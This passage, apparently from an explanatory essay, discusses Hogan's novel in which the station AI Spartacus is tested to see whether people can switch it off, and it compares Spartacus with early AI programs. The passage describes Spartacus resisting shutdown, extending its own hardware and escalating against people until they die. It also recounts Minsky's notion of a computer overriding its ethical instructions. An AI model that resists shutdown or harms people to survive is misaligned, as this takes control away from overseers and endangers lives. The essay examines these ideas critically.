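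The team also gives Spartacus the means to grow. Spartacus runs Janus, a nearly finished orbital city with a factory at one end. Its repair drones can reach all of its hardware and use materials from the factory to maintain and upgrade it. Unlike HACKER, which could rewrite its programs but not build itself a second hand, Spartacus can extend its own hardware. This ability is much closer to the spiral that worried Minsky than to any program his laboratory had running. Before the team leaves Earth, a laboratory test shows how Spartacus copes when people interfere with its drones.

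At first, life on Janus is pleasant and the system works well. Then people begin to disrupt its operations on purpose. The publisher's blurb for the comic version calls these "attacks" a series of escalating tests, with the destruction of the station as the last resort. Spartacus treats them only as faults to diagnose and fix. If someone cuts a power line, a drone can repair it. If the line fails again, Spartacus can lay a second one by another route. HACKER learned in the same way. It diagnosed a failure, worked out a repair from the diagnosis, and kept the repair for next time.

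Stanford Research Institute's robot Shakey had already shown how this might feel to a person facing the machine. If somebody moved the platform Shakey was heading for, the robot looked around, found it and carried on. One of the institute's scientists told Darrach that the person moving the platform felt "hunted by an intelligent machine", but Shakey was only looking for the platform and did not register that anyone was there.

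Spartacus doesn't understand the disruptions at first, but slowly becomes aware that something outside it is causing them. HACKER could never have reached this conclusion, because nothing else could move a block in its world, so every failure was its own. Winston's near misses suggest how a machine might reach it. If a line fails when a certain moving shape is in the corridor, and an identical line stays on when the corridor is empty, the shape is the one difference between the two cases. But Winston's program had a teacher to choose and label the cases, while Spartacus has to pick them out itself from everything that happens on a busy station, which no program of the 1970s could do.

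Once Spartacus connects its troubles with people, it can try to stop them from causing damage as well as repair it. The people respond with stronger measures, which Spartacus takes as further evidence that they are a threat. The fighting escalates and people die while each side is still trying to work out what the other is doing. None of this requires malice, and Minsky made the same point to Darrach about a computer that overrides its ethical instructions, which he attributed to creativity.

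Daily Kos describes the ending as happy, against nearly impossible odds, but does not say what happens. The second LibraryThing reviewer thought that Hector's protectiveness towards his dog hinted at it, which suggests that Spartacus comes to see the people on Janus as worth protecting too. If so, its last lesson is about other minds, and none of the real programs learned anything like that. In terms of the society of mind, the change could be pictured as a new manager holding the survival drive in check, but this is an interpretation, and Hogan is not known to have said it.

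### Would it really keep learning?

One objection to the novel is that it assumes away everything that stopped the real programs. Spartacus needs no teacher and never runs out of heuristics. Suppose a program makes 100 discoveries, and each leads on average to 0.8 more. The next rounds bring 80, then 64, then about 51, and the program stops after roughly 500 in all. If each discovery leads to 1.1 more instead, the fiftieth round after the first brings more than 11,000, and the rounds keep growing. AM behaved like the first program. In 1979 nobody knew how to build one like the second, which is what Spartacus is, and Hogan could only suppose that somebody would by the middle of the next century.

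In Hogan's defence, the experiment on Janus is meant to test whether people could still switch off a machine that keeps improving, so the novel has to assume that such a machine is possible. This defence works well for the fighting, since a system that keeps learning and has a drive to survive will plausibly resist people who attack it. It is less convincing for the ending. Whether Spartacus would come to value people, or only get better at defeating them, depends on how it learns, and the real programs offered no guide to that.
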